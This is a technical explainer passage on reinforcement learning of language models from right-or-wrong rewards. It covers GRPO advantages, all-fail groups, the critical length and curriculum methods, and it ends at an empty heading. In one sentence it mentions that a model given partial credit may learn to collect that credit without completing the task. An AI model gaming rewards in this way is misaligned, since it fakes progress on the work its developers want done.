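# Splitting Hard Reasoning Tasks into Easier Ones for Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

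## How reinforcement learning from right-or-wrong rewards works, and why it stalls

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts problems and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. This stage follows pre-training, the much larger first stage in which the model learns to predict text from books, code and the web. Much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning. But a model that never solves a problem never earns a reward on it, so it learns nothing from training on that problem. Some methods address this by splitting hard tasks into easier ones. The model trains on smaller versions or pieces of the task that it sometimes gets right, in the hope that the skill carries over to the whole task.

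A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers call this rule for assigning probabilities the policy, and training changes it. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning in question, even if its developers have already tuned it to follow instructions. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, sampled from the policy. Because the draws are random, the same policy can solve a problem in one rollout and fail it in the next, so each problem has a success rate, p, for a given policy.

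Countdown is a number puzzle that researchers often use as a test bed. The model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to hit a target. For example, it can make 80 from 2, 5, 7 and 25 with (25 + 7) × 5 ÷ 2. A program evaluates the model's final expression and awards 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. For programming tasks the check runs tests on the code, and for mathematics it compares the final answer with a known one. Such rewards are easy to compute, and nobody has to grade the reasoning. But a rollout that reaches 160 and doesn't halve it earns 0, the same as one that makes no progress. When the current policy almost never passes the check, the reward is sparse, meaning that most rollouts carry no information about how to improve.

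The usual measure of what a policy can reach with several tries is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k rollouts solves the problem. If the rollouts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem with a success rate of 5% has a pass@1 of 5%, a pass@16 of 56% and a pass@64 of 96%. For a whole benchmark, researchers average pass@k over the problems. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) points out that each k then reflects a different range of difficulty, since easy problems already count at low k and hard ones only at high k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that putting a measured success rate into the formula underestimates pass@k on average. The better estimate is the probability that k rollouts, picked at random without replacement from a larger pool, include a correct one. With one correct rollout in a pool of 16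 and k = 8, this gives 50%, against 40% from the simple formula.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a now widely used algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The standard method before it trained a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an attempt would earn, and used that prediction as a baseline. GRPO drops the second network and uses the results of the model's other attempts at the same problem as the baseline.

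For each problem, GRPO samples a group of G rollouts and scores them. It then computes an advantage for each rollout, which measures how much better that rollout did than the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i. The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage, in proportion to the advantage. With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces the useless steps in a successful rollout along with the good ones. It takes many groups for the updates to favor the useful steps over the useless ones.

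Suppose G is 16, as in *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, and one rollout succeeds. The mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375), about 0.242. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242, about +3.87, and each of the fifteen failures gets (0 − 0.0625) / 0.242, about −0.26. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which gives +3.75 and −0.25.) The single success therefore pushes the model strongly toward whatever that rollout did. With eight successes and eight failures, the advantages are +1 and −1. DAPO scores a wrong answer as −1 instead of 0, but the advantages are the same because the formula cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards.

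If all sixteen attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, and the standard deviation is also 0. The formula then gives 0/0, which is undefined, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard implementations in setting the advantage to zero for the whole group. The model may have generated many thousands of tokens of reasoning in this all-fail group, but the rewards don't change the model. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, call this a zero-reward barrier. The advantages are also zero when every rollout succeeds, but in that case the model has little left to learn.

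When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, the original GRPO can still update the model through its KL term, a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model that does not depend on rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated this penalty by training a small model only on 190 mathematics problems that it had either always failed or always solved across 512 rollouts. The advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates, which kept the model near its starting point and taught it nothing new. DAPO omits the penalty, so a group in which every rollout fails has no effect.

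### Why problems at even odds teach the most

GRPO learns by comparing rollouts within a group, so the group needs at least one success and one failure. On a problem with success rate p, two random rollouts get different rewards with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at p = 0.5, 18% at p = 0.1 and about 2% at p = 0.01. The variance of a right-or-wrong reward is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5. *Prompt replay* (2026) derives the same peak from a first-order approximation of how much one update can improve the policy, using a version of the advantage that isn't divided by the standard deviation.

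That division softens the effect without removing it. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, proved that the total size of the advantages in a group is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. For a group of 16 with one success, that total is about half what it is for an evenly split group. With no successes it is zero, which is why researchers who train on hard problems care so much about the difference between no successes and one. Reward variance is also only a stand-in for the full update. As *Manifold Bandits* (2026) notes, the update also depends on how the policy's probabilities respond to a change in its parameters, which can differ between problems with the same success rate.

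### What length does to the success rate

Many hard problems are hard because they are long. The horizon of a problem is the number of dependent steps that must all go right for the final answer to be right. If each step succeeds independently with probability s, a rollout of n steps succeeds with probability sⁿ. Even at 80% per step, the chance of success falls quickly as the horizon grows.

| Steps | One rollout succeeds | A group of 16 contains a success | Average rollouts per success |
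|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 99.8% | 3 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 17% | 87 |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 0.02% | about 70,000 |

The third column is pass@16. At 20 steps, five in six groups are all-fail. At 50 steps, a training run would go through more than 4,000 groups on average before the first one that gave it any learning signal.

By the same arithmetic, raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 95% makes a 50-step rollout succeed 7.7% of the time, so 72% of groups of 16 contain a success. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this point using the longest task a model can complete half the time, which is about 3 steps at 80% accuracy, between 6 and 7 at 90%, and 69 at 99%. A modest gain on short pieces can therefore make a hopeless long problem trainable, which is much of the case for splitting.

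The table's assumption of independence is a simplification. The same study found that real models' accuracy changes over a long task and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes. Corrections make long problems easier than the table implies, while falling accuracy makes them harder. The learning signal still clearly weakens as problems get longer. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes useful signals as hard to find in an exponentially growing space of attempts, and there is an exact result for how the update shrinks with length in a simplified model.

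### How often groups fail completely

A group of rollouts can all fail even when the true success rate is above zero. At a success rate of 10%, eight rollouts all fail 43% of the time. Sixteen failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any success rate up to about 17%, and 512 failures with any rate up to about 0.6%. A policy gives nearly every token some probability, so the success rate is hardly ever exactly zero. In practice, "zero" means that no rollout succeeded within the sampling budget.

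Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, take this argument furthest and claim that the signal is lost only because too few samples are drawn. The small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of a set of mathematics problems in one attempt (pass@1) and 81.3% within 256 attempts (pass@256), so many problems that look impossible in a small group of samples are merely hard. The argument is right for those problems, but nearly a fifth of the set stayed unsolved after 256 attempts, and drawing more samples becomes impractical when success is rare enough. A 50-step problem with an 80% chance of success at each step would need about 49,000 rollouts for an even chance of one success.

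Recent measurements show that all-fail groups are common. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged 800 groups of four rollouts while training Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, on grade-school word problems. Every rollout failed in 54.75% of the groups and every rollout succeeded in another 14.5%, so less than a third gave any training signal. Koyluoglu had a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each before any further training. On 51.4% of the problems, the eight answers were either all right or all wrong.

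On programming, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, trained LLaMA-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 200 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. They also used groups of four. Over the run, 83% of individual responses earned a reward of 0, a figure they call reward collapse, and 74% of groups had zero advantages. The reward stayed at zero for roughly the first 600 training steps. The 83% counts single rollouts, so it is not the share of all-fail groups. If every rollout had the same 83% chance of failing, only about 47% of groups of four would fail together. The measured 74% is much higher because failures cluster, on particular problems and in the early part of training. (It also includes any groups that succeeded throughout.)

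Nie and colleagues explain that, for a fixed average success rate, uniform groups become more common as problems vary more in difficulty. The average success rate in their sample was 32.5%. If every problem had that success rate, 56% of groups of two would agree, but they measured 90%. The model never solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved 22.5%. An average score on a training set can therefore hide that most of the set is useless for training.

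Larger groups reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with 16 rollouts per mathematics problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter model still produced no correct rollout for 33.6% of problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model produced none for 24.4%. The researchers also followed two variants of GRPO through training. At each checkpoint, they compared the share of problems with no correct rollout against the variant's test score relative to the better of the two, and found a correlation of −0.86. This strong correlation cannot show that all-fail groups caused the lower scores, because a weaker model fails more problems outright whatever the cause of its weakness.

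The group-size experiment by Nie and colleagues comes closer to showing it. Their model scored 25.5% on the test set before training. After 200 steps of GRPO, it reached 28.4% with groups of four and 81.7% with groups of eight. A starting score of 25.5% is low for a recent model of that size on such simple problems, so part of what it learned may have been how to format or finish its answers. Still, the same model learned far more from the same problems when each group had twice as many chances of a success.

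### What better sampling can and cannot fix

Several remedies keep the same problems but change how the algorithm allocates its rollouts. DAPO keeps sampling and discards groups that are all right or all wrong, so that every group in the batch provides a signal. This wastes the discarded rollouts, including those on the hardest problems. In the comparison by Zhang, Han and colleagues, the share of problems with no correct rollout was the same under DAPO as under GRPO, at 34.5% and 24.9% for the two model sizes. Their own method gives extra attempts to problems that have failed so far, and it reduced these shares to 26.1% and 17.8%. Koyluoglu's method predicts before sampling which problems will give mixed results, and it needed about half as many rollouts as DAPO to reach the same accuracy. As he acknowledges, no choice of problems can create a signal where the success rate is zero.

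Nie and colleagues changed the baseline instead, so that a success always counts +1 and a failure always −1, whatever the rest of the group did. An all-fail group then still pushes the model away from what it tried. With groups of four, their model reached 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for GRPO. This only partly overcomes the barrier, because the model learns from a group of failures what to avoid but not what to do instead. On average the push is still toward success, but its size depends on how strongly small changes in the policy affect p, and that effect fades as correct solutions become extremely rare. Nie and colleagues found the largest gains in moderately weak models above some minimum level of ability.

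Training on other problems can also make an unsolved problem solvable, because all problems share the same parameters and an update from one changes the success rate on others. In a programming experiment in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, the model improved as much on tasks it never trained on as on those it did, from 0.44 to 0.77 at pass@1. Koyluoglu cites a training run for search agents in which about 20% of the questions went from giving no signal to giving some. The other problems must be close enough to the hard one for the learning to carry over and easy enough to earn rewards now.

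### A long problem is not the same as an unfamiliar one

Factors other than length can also lower the success rate. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, trace sparse rewards to a distribution gap, the difference between a model's pre-training data and the problems it must solve. A large gap lowers accuracy, so fewer attempts earn a reward.

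Long tasks are often unfamiliar too, but length and unfamiliarity affect the success rate differently. Adding up a column of a hundred numbers is long but familiar. At 98% accuracy per step, a rollout of 100 steps still succeeds 13% of the time, which is plenty for GRPO. A two-line program in a newly invented language is short but unfamiliar, and if the model gets each line right 2% of the time, it succeeds once in 2,500 attempts. In the independent-steps calculation, length adds more factors to the product, while unfamiliarity makes each factor smaller. Splitting a long, familiar task therefore gives pieces that the model can do, but splitting an unfamiliar one may only give smaller tasks that it still can't do.

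Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, separated the two by controlling all of a model's training data. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic word problems, varying the number of operations independently of the story (animals in a zoo, teachers in a school). Models that had seen only problems of 2 to 10 operations almost never solved ones with 15 to 20, even in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems of intermediate length, 11 to 14 operations, raised their pass@128 on the longer problems too.

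To test unfamiliarity, they pre-trained models on one type of story at every length up to 20 operations, and on at most a small amount of a second type, all of it two-operation problems. Reinforcement learning then used both types equally, at all lengths. When the second type had made up none of the pre-training data, or 0.1% of it, the skill did not transfer. At 1% it did, up to the full 20 operations. The reinforcement learning data included short problems of the second type, but these did not make up for too little exposure in pre-training. These are tiny models on artificial problems, so the 1% figure can't be assumed to hold elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that splitting helps more dependably when problems are long than when they are unfamiliar. It also bears on the disputed question of whether reinforcement learning adds abilities at all.

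### Ways to split a task

Training on easy material before hard is an older idea than language models of this kind. In modern machine learning, researchers usually trace it to Bengio and colleagues (2009), who named it curriculum learning. A curriculum is a plan for how hard the model's training problems should be at each stage. It requires easier problems, and there are several ways to get them. The Countdown puzzle from earlier can illustrate most of these.

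- Easier instances are smaller or simpler problems of the same kind. Parashar and colleagues use Countdown with two numbers as a step toward Countdown with six. The small puzzle mostly exercises arithmetic, while the large one also requires judging how far away the target is and backing out of dead ends.
- Shorter chains apply where a task consists of similar steps in sequence, each using the result of the one before. The steps stay as they are and only their number changes, so the model might train on two linked questions before it meets ten. This attacks the horizon directly.
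- Subproblems are parts of one particular hard problem, posed as questions with their own checkable answers. For the puzzle with target 80, a subproblem could be to make 160 from 5, 7 and 25.
- Later starting points keep the hard problem and hand the model the beginning of a correct solution. Given "25 + 7 = 32", it has two operations left to find instead of three. As it improves, the starting point can move back toward the beginning.
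- Partial credit leaves the task whole and splits the reward. A program that passes six of ten tests might earn 0.6 instead of 0, so that two failed attempts can differ and the group has a contrast to learn from.

Unlike the other approaches, partial credit changes what the model is rewarded for. DeepSeekMath already included a version in which a second model scores every reasoning step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that follow. Parashar and colleagues object that such fine-grained rewards take a lot of labour to design and rarely fit more than one task. A model may also learn to earn partial credit without ever completing the task.

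The methods require different things from the person running the training. A generator can produce easier Countdown puzzles with almost no effort, but few real tasks can be made easier by changing a setting. Starting the model partway through a problem requires a correct solution, which may not be available for the hardest problems. Using subproblems requires a person or model that can work out how to divide the problem, and every subproblem needs an answer that a program can check.

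## Why the learning signal shrinks as problems get longer

The independent-steps calculation shows how quickly success becomes rare as a task gets longer. It leaves open how much a model learns when it does succeed, and whether lucky successes can keep training going. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* answers both questions for a small transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models, on a puzzle simple enough to analyse mathematically. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, another name for training on automatically checked results.)

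### A puzzle of moves in the right order

The puzzle has d states, pictured here as squares on a board, and a set of moves. Each move sends every square to one specific square. A problem consists of a starting square and a list of L moves. The model must apply the moves in the right order and write down the square it reaches after each one. It earns a reward of 1 if the last square is right and 0 otherwise.

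From the start, the model can work out what any single move does, because this skill is built into a frozen part of the network. It has to learn which move comes next. Each move in the list has a label, each line of the answer has another, and a fixed code that the model isn't given links the two. To write line 3, the model has to find the move whose label the code links to line 3's label. It does this with attention, the mechanism that weights each item in a transformer's input. At first, all L moves get the same weight, 1/L, and training has to concentrate the weight on the right move.

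This setup represents a base model that has every primitive skill (every single operation a solution needs) but can't yet combine them. Real models have many layers, make mistakes on single steps and often have to work out what the steps are. The puzzle leaves all of this out, which isolates the effect of length but limits how far the results apply to real models.

### The critical length

The frozen part of the network gives more weight to squares that the listed moves lead to, and this weight grows with the move's attention. If a move has attention a, the square it leads to has a relative weight of d^(C·a), where the constant C measures how strongly the frozen part responds. Every other square has a relative weight of about 1, but there are nearly d of them.

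Suppose d is 1,000 and C is 4. With two moves in the list, each has attention 1/2, and the square it leads to gets a weight of 1,000², or a million, far more than the other thousand or so squares combined. The model picks one of the two moves at random at each step and gets both steps right a quarter of the time, which is often enough to learn from. With ten moves, each square gets a weight of only 1,000^0.4, or about 16, so all ten together weigh about 160, compared with 990 for the rest of the board. The model then picks the right next square 1.4% of the time, and the probability of getting ten steps right in a row is about one in four billion billion.

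The constant C therefore sets a critical length. The researchers prove that training on outcome rewards works for every length from 2 up to C. After a number of updates polynomial in d, the model earns nearly full reward and puts nearly all its attention on the right move. For lengths above 2C, they prove that the update at the start of training is exponentially small in L. Their theorems don't cover lengths between C and 2C.

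The proofs concern REINFORCE, a 1992 ancestor of GRPO that raises the probability of each rollout in proportion to its reward. They show that the average update over all possible rollouts is almost zero, so the problem isn't an unlucky sample. Sampling more rollouts would only give a more accurate estimate of that update.

The reward still isn't always zero, because a model that moves almost at random ends on the right square about once in d attempts. With 1,000 states, about 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain a success. The model learns almost nothing from these successes, because the update for a given step depends on how much more often the right move occurs in successful rollouts than in all rollouts. When every other step is close to random, the final square carries almost no information about whether that step was right, and the successful rollouts contain nearly as many wrong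 moves as the failed ones. The learning signal can therefore be lost even when a group contains a success and so produces nonzero advantages.

### How the signal depends on length and skill

Once the model rarely confuses the right move with others in the list, the update follows a simple formula. Let Δ be the per-step margin, which is the probability of the right next square minus the probability of a square that no listed move leads to. On a large board the second probability is tiny, so Δ is close to the per-step success rate. The chance of a reward is then about Δ^L, plus the 1/d from lucky guesses, and the size of the update is proportional to

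Δ^L (1 − Δ)

A rough calculation explains both factors. Δ^L increases with Δ at a rate of L·Δ^(L−1). Δ changes with the attention scores at a rate roughly proportional to Δ(1 − Δ), because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves when the score behind it changes. The researchers' training rule divides by L, so multiplying the two rates gives a learning signal roughly proportional to Δ^L(1 − Δ).

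| Per-step margin Δ | L = 5 | L = 15 | L = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | 0.000000000000014 |
| 0.8 | 0.066 | 0.0070 | 0.0000087 |
| 0.95 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.0050 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

At a margin of 0.8, a chain of 5 moves gives about 7,500 times as much signal as a chain of 45. At 0.99, it gives only 1.5 times as much. The table overstates the signal from long chains, because the same attention scores produce a lower margin on a longer list, where 44 wrong moves draw attention away instead of 4.

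For each length, the signal is largest when Δ equals L/(L + 1), which is 0.83 for 5 moves and 0.98 for 45. These values give success rates of 40% for 5 moves and 37% for 45. Both are close to the 50% rate at which GRPO's groups are most informative, although the formula comes from a different algorithm.

### Why feedback on every step avoids the problem

The researchers also train the same network, from the same uniform start, by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate correct answers. At each step the model is given the true current square, and its prediction for the next square is compared with the correct one. A mistake at step 3 therefore doesn't affect what the model learns at step 4, and the product of L probabilities never arises. The researchers prove that this method learns chains well beyond the critical length, and that training time grows at most roughly in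 proportion to the length. The flat region therefore comes from the reward, not from the network or its starting point. But supervised training requires someone to supply every intermediate square.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, studied a task in which the model sees a string of random bits and must tell whether the number of ones in a hidden half of the positions is odd or even. If the model is wrong about even one of those positions, its answer is right only half the time, which is no better than chance. Partial progress therefore doesn't improve accuracy, and networks that learn only from the final answer are known to fail at this task.

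Wies and his co-authors added intermediate labels for whether the count is odd or even, first over two of the secret positions, then over four, and so on up to the full set. Each label follows from two earlier ones. They proved that with these labels, a simple recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time, learns the task in a polynomial number of updates. Errors build up from step to step, but the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates on the individual steps.

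The paper's general theorem is stronger. Under standard assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory, some tasks are so hard to learn from final answers alone that no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than guessing, yet a network can learn them from intermediate labels. The theorem proves that such tasks exist, but not that hard tasks are typically like this. With enough intermediate labels, a network can learn any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. These results concern supervised labels, which give the model the right intermediate answers. A reward for a subproblem is weaker because it only confirms a right answer once the model has found it.

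### Mixing short and long chains

Reinforcement learning can get past the critical length without any intermediate answers if the training set contains chains of several lengths. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* analyses an even mixture in which the shortest chains have length C and each further length is R times the one before. All lengths are present from the first update, with no schedule. The model uses the same attention scores at every length, so what it learns about the code from short chains also helps with long ones. It masters the short chains first and then the longer ones, which the researchers call an implicit curriculum.

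The size of the jumps determines how well this works. As the model masters one length, the factor 1 − Δ shrinks and that length stops supplying much signal. The next length starts to supply signal only when its own Δ^L is no longer negligible. If the next length is only a few times longer, its signal picks up before the old one fades, and the model learns from both. If it is far longer, the old signal fades first, and the model learns slowly from what little signal the short chains still provide. Its attention keeps sharpening, but the reward on the long chains stays near zero for a long time. Once the model can solve some of them, their reward rises sharply. Researchers call this pattern grokking.

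A plateau starts when the model solves one length 99% of the time and ends when it solves the next length 1% of the time. Ignoring factors common to both cases, the plateau lasts on the order of d^(C−1) updates when the ratio R grows without limit as d grows, and at most on the order of d^(C−1−C²/(C+R)) updates when R is a fixed number of at least 2. With C = 4, as in the earlier illustration, the exponent is 3 when R grows without limit, at most 1.9 when R = 10, and at most 1/3 when R = 2. Even the longest of these plateaus is short compared with the wait when training only on long chains, which grows exponentially with L.

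To test the theory, the researchers trained a one-layer network on 96 states arranged in a circle, where each move is a rotation. The network earned nearly full reward when trained only on chains of length 5, but the reward stayed nearly flat when it trained only on length 15 or only on length 45. When it trained on a mixture of lengths 5, 15 and 45, it learned them in order of length, with short plateaus. With a mixture of 5 and 35, the reward on length 35 stayed near zero for the whole run. The successful mixture had the longer maximum length, so an easier target can't explain the difference. The likely cause is the intermediate length of 15. The failed run shows the plateau that the theory predicts but not the sudden rise at the end of it.

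Rotations don't quite match the theorems, which assume that the order of moves matters, so that a correct final square is good evidence of a correct path. Rotations are commutative, so turning by 3 and then by 5 has the same effect as turning by 5 and then by 3. A model that uses each move once, in any order, therefore also earns the reward. The researchers chose rotations for convenience and consider the effect mild at these lengths. The count supports this view, since only 120 of the 3,125 ways to pick one of five moves at each of five steps (under 4%) use each move once, and the share is much smaller for longer chains.

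They also trained two language models with GRPO to multiply pairs of N-digit numbers. The smaller one, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates when it trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates. The larger one, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned from four-, five- or six-digit numbers, and its skill carried over to numbers of up to nine digits. The length at which training fails therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

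In mixtures with small gaps, such as 4, 6 and 10 digits for the larger model, accuracy rose on one length after another, and even the longest reached a nontrivial level. With wider gaps, such as 4, 10 and 18 digits, accuracy on the middle length plateaued for a long time and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero. This matches the prediction but doesn't give a general rule for how large a jump can be. Tripling the length worked on the circle, but for the smaller model, a mixture of 3, 6 and 9 digits already counted as having wide gaps, even though its largest jump is a doubling. Multiplying longer numbers also takes disproportionately more work, and long numbers are rarer in pre-training text. The theory varies only length, but the researchers point out that harder problems in practice may also require rarer skills, or planning and search.

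### Easy problems can matter even when hard ones earn rewards

Another theoretical study, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), finds the same need for short problems. A one-layer transformer is given the links of two separate chains, jumbled together, and a starting point on one of them. It has to name the end of that chain, and it may list other points on the way. Problems that start near the end take few steps. On long problems, a model that moves between points at random gets the reward about half the time, because there are only two possible answers.

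The researchers proved that if every training problem starts far from the end, the model's behavior hardly changes from its initial state, even over a training time exponential in the length of the chains. This is true even though these long problems would look ideal for training by success rate alone. If a fixed share of the problems start within a few steps of the end, the model learns to follow the chain link by link, in a time that grows at most with the square of the length, and can then start from anywhere. A success rate near 50% is therefore a good sign only when success depends on getting the steps right.

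The proof requires a model that is already more likely, even if only slightly, to move forward along a chain than backward. It also excludes problems of medium difficulty from the training set, but including them did no harm in experiments.

They then tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter language model, on systems of equations in which variables depend on one another. After training only on problems at difficulty 15, it solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. After training on an even mix of difficulties 1 to 15, it solved 96.2%. A mix of 1 to 10, which contained no problem as hard as the test, still gave 91.6%. Simple problems still helped when the researchers held fixed the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. Training only on very simple problems also failed. The theorem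 describes a complete standstill, whereas the run on difficulty 15 alone reached 52.9%, but it had levelled off, so more of the same training was unlikely to close the gap.

### How much a curriculum can save

In *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that training in stages is more efficient when all the stages together take less work than learning the target directly. With sparse rewards, the amount of work depends mainly on how many rollouts it takes to find one correct solution. Suppose a problem has six steps with ten options each, and the base model chooses at random. It finds a correct solution about once in a million rollouts. If it first masters step one, then steps one and two, and so on, each stage adds only one unfamiliar choice and needs about ten rollouts per success. One success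 at each of the six stages then takes about 60 rollouts in total, compared with about a million for one success on the full problem.

The researchers prove reductions of this kind, from exponential to polynomial, for a transformer on tasks with this branching structure. The proof covers two schedules, one in which the problems get longer and one in which the hints get shorter. Both require difficulty to rise gradually. If nearly all the difficulty is in one step, the stage that introduces it takes about as much training as the whole problem, so the curriculum helps very little. The other evidence comes from simulations.

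A learner can also save work by choosing which problems to train on. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that concentrates on the problems its current model gets wrong. Let K be roughly the number of rollouts the base model needs for one fully correct solution, and ε the target error rate. Without a curriculum, the work grows in proportion to K/ε, but with this choice of problems it grows in proportion to about K + 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. For K = 1,000 and an error rate of 1%, that is 1,100 units of work instead of 100,000. However, the total still includes K, which grows exponentially with the length of the problem.

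To reduce K itself, the learner has to split the problems. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks much like the puzzle of moves, in which a rule updates a state T times. It assumes that the base model can solve short blocks of B steps but almost never all T steps. The algorithm cuts a long problem into blocks and samples guesses for the state at the end of the first block until a checker accepts one. The next block starts from that state. The algorithm trains on the blocks and then chains the resulting short-range models together.

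In the earlier example with 80% accuracy per step, ten blocks of 5 steps take about 30 rollouts, against about 70,000 for all 50 steps at once. The full cost includes further factors, such as the model's complexity. Chaining also needs high accuracy on each block. To keep the failure rate of the ten-block chain below a quarter, the guarantee requires each block to fail at most 2.5% of the time. The algorithm reaches this accuracy by training several models, each with more emphasis on the earlier models' mistakes, and combining their outputs by vote.

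This guarantee requires a checker that can verify the state at the end of each block as well as the final answer. The current state and the next input must fully determine the next state, which rules out tasks where a step depends on the full history. The base model must also have a reasonable chance of solving every possible block from every possible starting state, so the guarantee is of little use when even one kind of step is unfamiliar to the model.

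## Sorting a task into four difficulty levels

A curriculum starts with a way to sort problems by difficulty. E2H Reasoner (short for "easy to hard"), a method Parashar and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, sorts a task's training problems into four levels (trivial, easy, medium and hard) and gradually shifts training from trivial problems to hard ones. It changes only how often the model trains on problems from each level, and keeps GRPO and the reward the same.

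The first of the researchers' two reasons for splitting a task this way is the distribution gap, which makes rewards on the target task rare. The intermediate levels are meant to bridge the gap between the pre-training data and the target. Two-number Countdown puzzles are supposed to be close to the pre-training data, three-number puzzles close to two-number ones, and so on. The researchers don't measure this closeness directly. They order problems by length, official level or error rate, none of which shows how far a problem lies from the pre-training data.

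The other reason for sorting problems by difficulty is to avoid designing a separate reward for each skill a hard problem requires. With sorted problems, the ordinary outcome reward can reinforce individual skills. A two-number puzzle is nearly all arithmetic, so rewarding a correct solution effectively rewards arithmetic.

### How the levels are set

Three of the five tasks come with a natural measure of difficulty. In Blocksworld, a planning puzzle, the model must list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another, and the number of moves sets the level. In Countdown, the level depends on how many numbers the problem contains. MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, has official levels from 1 to 5. The researchers leave one further level out of training to test whether the skill carries over to harder problems.

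| Task | Trivial | Easy | Medium | Hard | Test only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (moves in the plan) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Countdown (numbers) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| MATH (official level) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A trivial Blocksworld problem requires one correct move out of four possible moves, so even a model that guesses will often earn a reward.

GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) have no such labels, so the base model answers each question 20 times and its error rate sets the level. Parashar and colleagues describe the cut-offs in two ways. Their main text divides the questions into quartiles, which gives four groups of about equal size. Their appendix uses fixed limits at error rates of 25%, 50% and 75%, which can give very unequal groups. In both versions, a question the model never solves in 20 attempts lands in the same group as one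 it solves four times, even though GRPO can learn from the second straight away but usually not from the first.

The number of levels seems to matter little for the better of the two schedules, which reached 78.6% on GSM8K with three levels, 78.7% with four and 78.5% with five.

### Forgetting and overfitting

The traditional curriculum trains on one level at a time, from easiest to hardest. Parashar and colleagues warn that the model may forget the easier levels while it trains on the harder ones. They also warn that it may overfit to the trivial level by learning short answers or shortcuts that earn rewards there but fail at the other levels.

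Their results include a clear example of each. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in most of their comparisons, solved 96.1% of two-number Countdown puzzles after training on an even mix of levels but only 57.7% after the traditional curriculum. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, which has twice as many parameters, solved every one-move Blocksworld problem after the traditional curriculum but none of the longer ones. It had trained on plans of two, four and six moves after the trivial stage, but apparently hadn't learned to write them.

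Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, offer a way to predict forgetting. Let g_i be the gradient for level i, which determines how an update on that level changes the model's parameters. They define the relative transfer from level j to level i as

Re(i, j) = (g_i · g_j) / (g_i · g_i)

A value of 1 means an update on level j helps level i as much as an update on level i itself would, and a negative value means it hurts level i. On Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles kept improving the easier ones, and a strict easy-to-hard order did best, with 20.5% against 16.4% for random order. On a set of programming problems, training on the hardest level helped the easier ones much less, and random order did better, with 60.7% against 58.0% for easy-to-hard order. These experiments trained models to imitate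 worked solutions, so the results are not direct evidence about GRPO, though the formula applies, to a first approximation, to any gradient-based training.

### The two schedules

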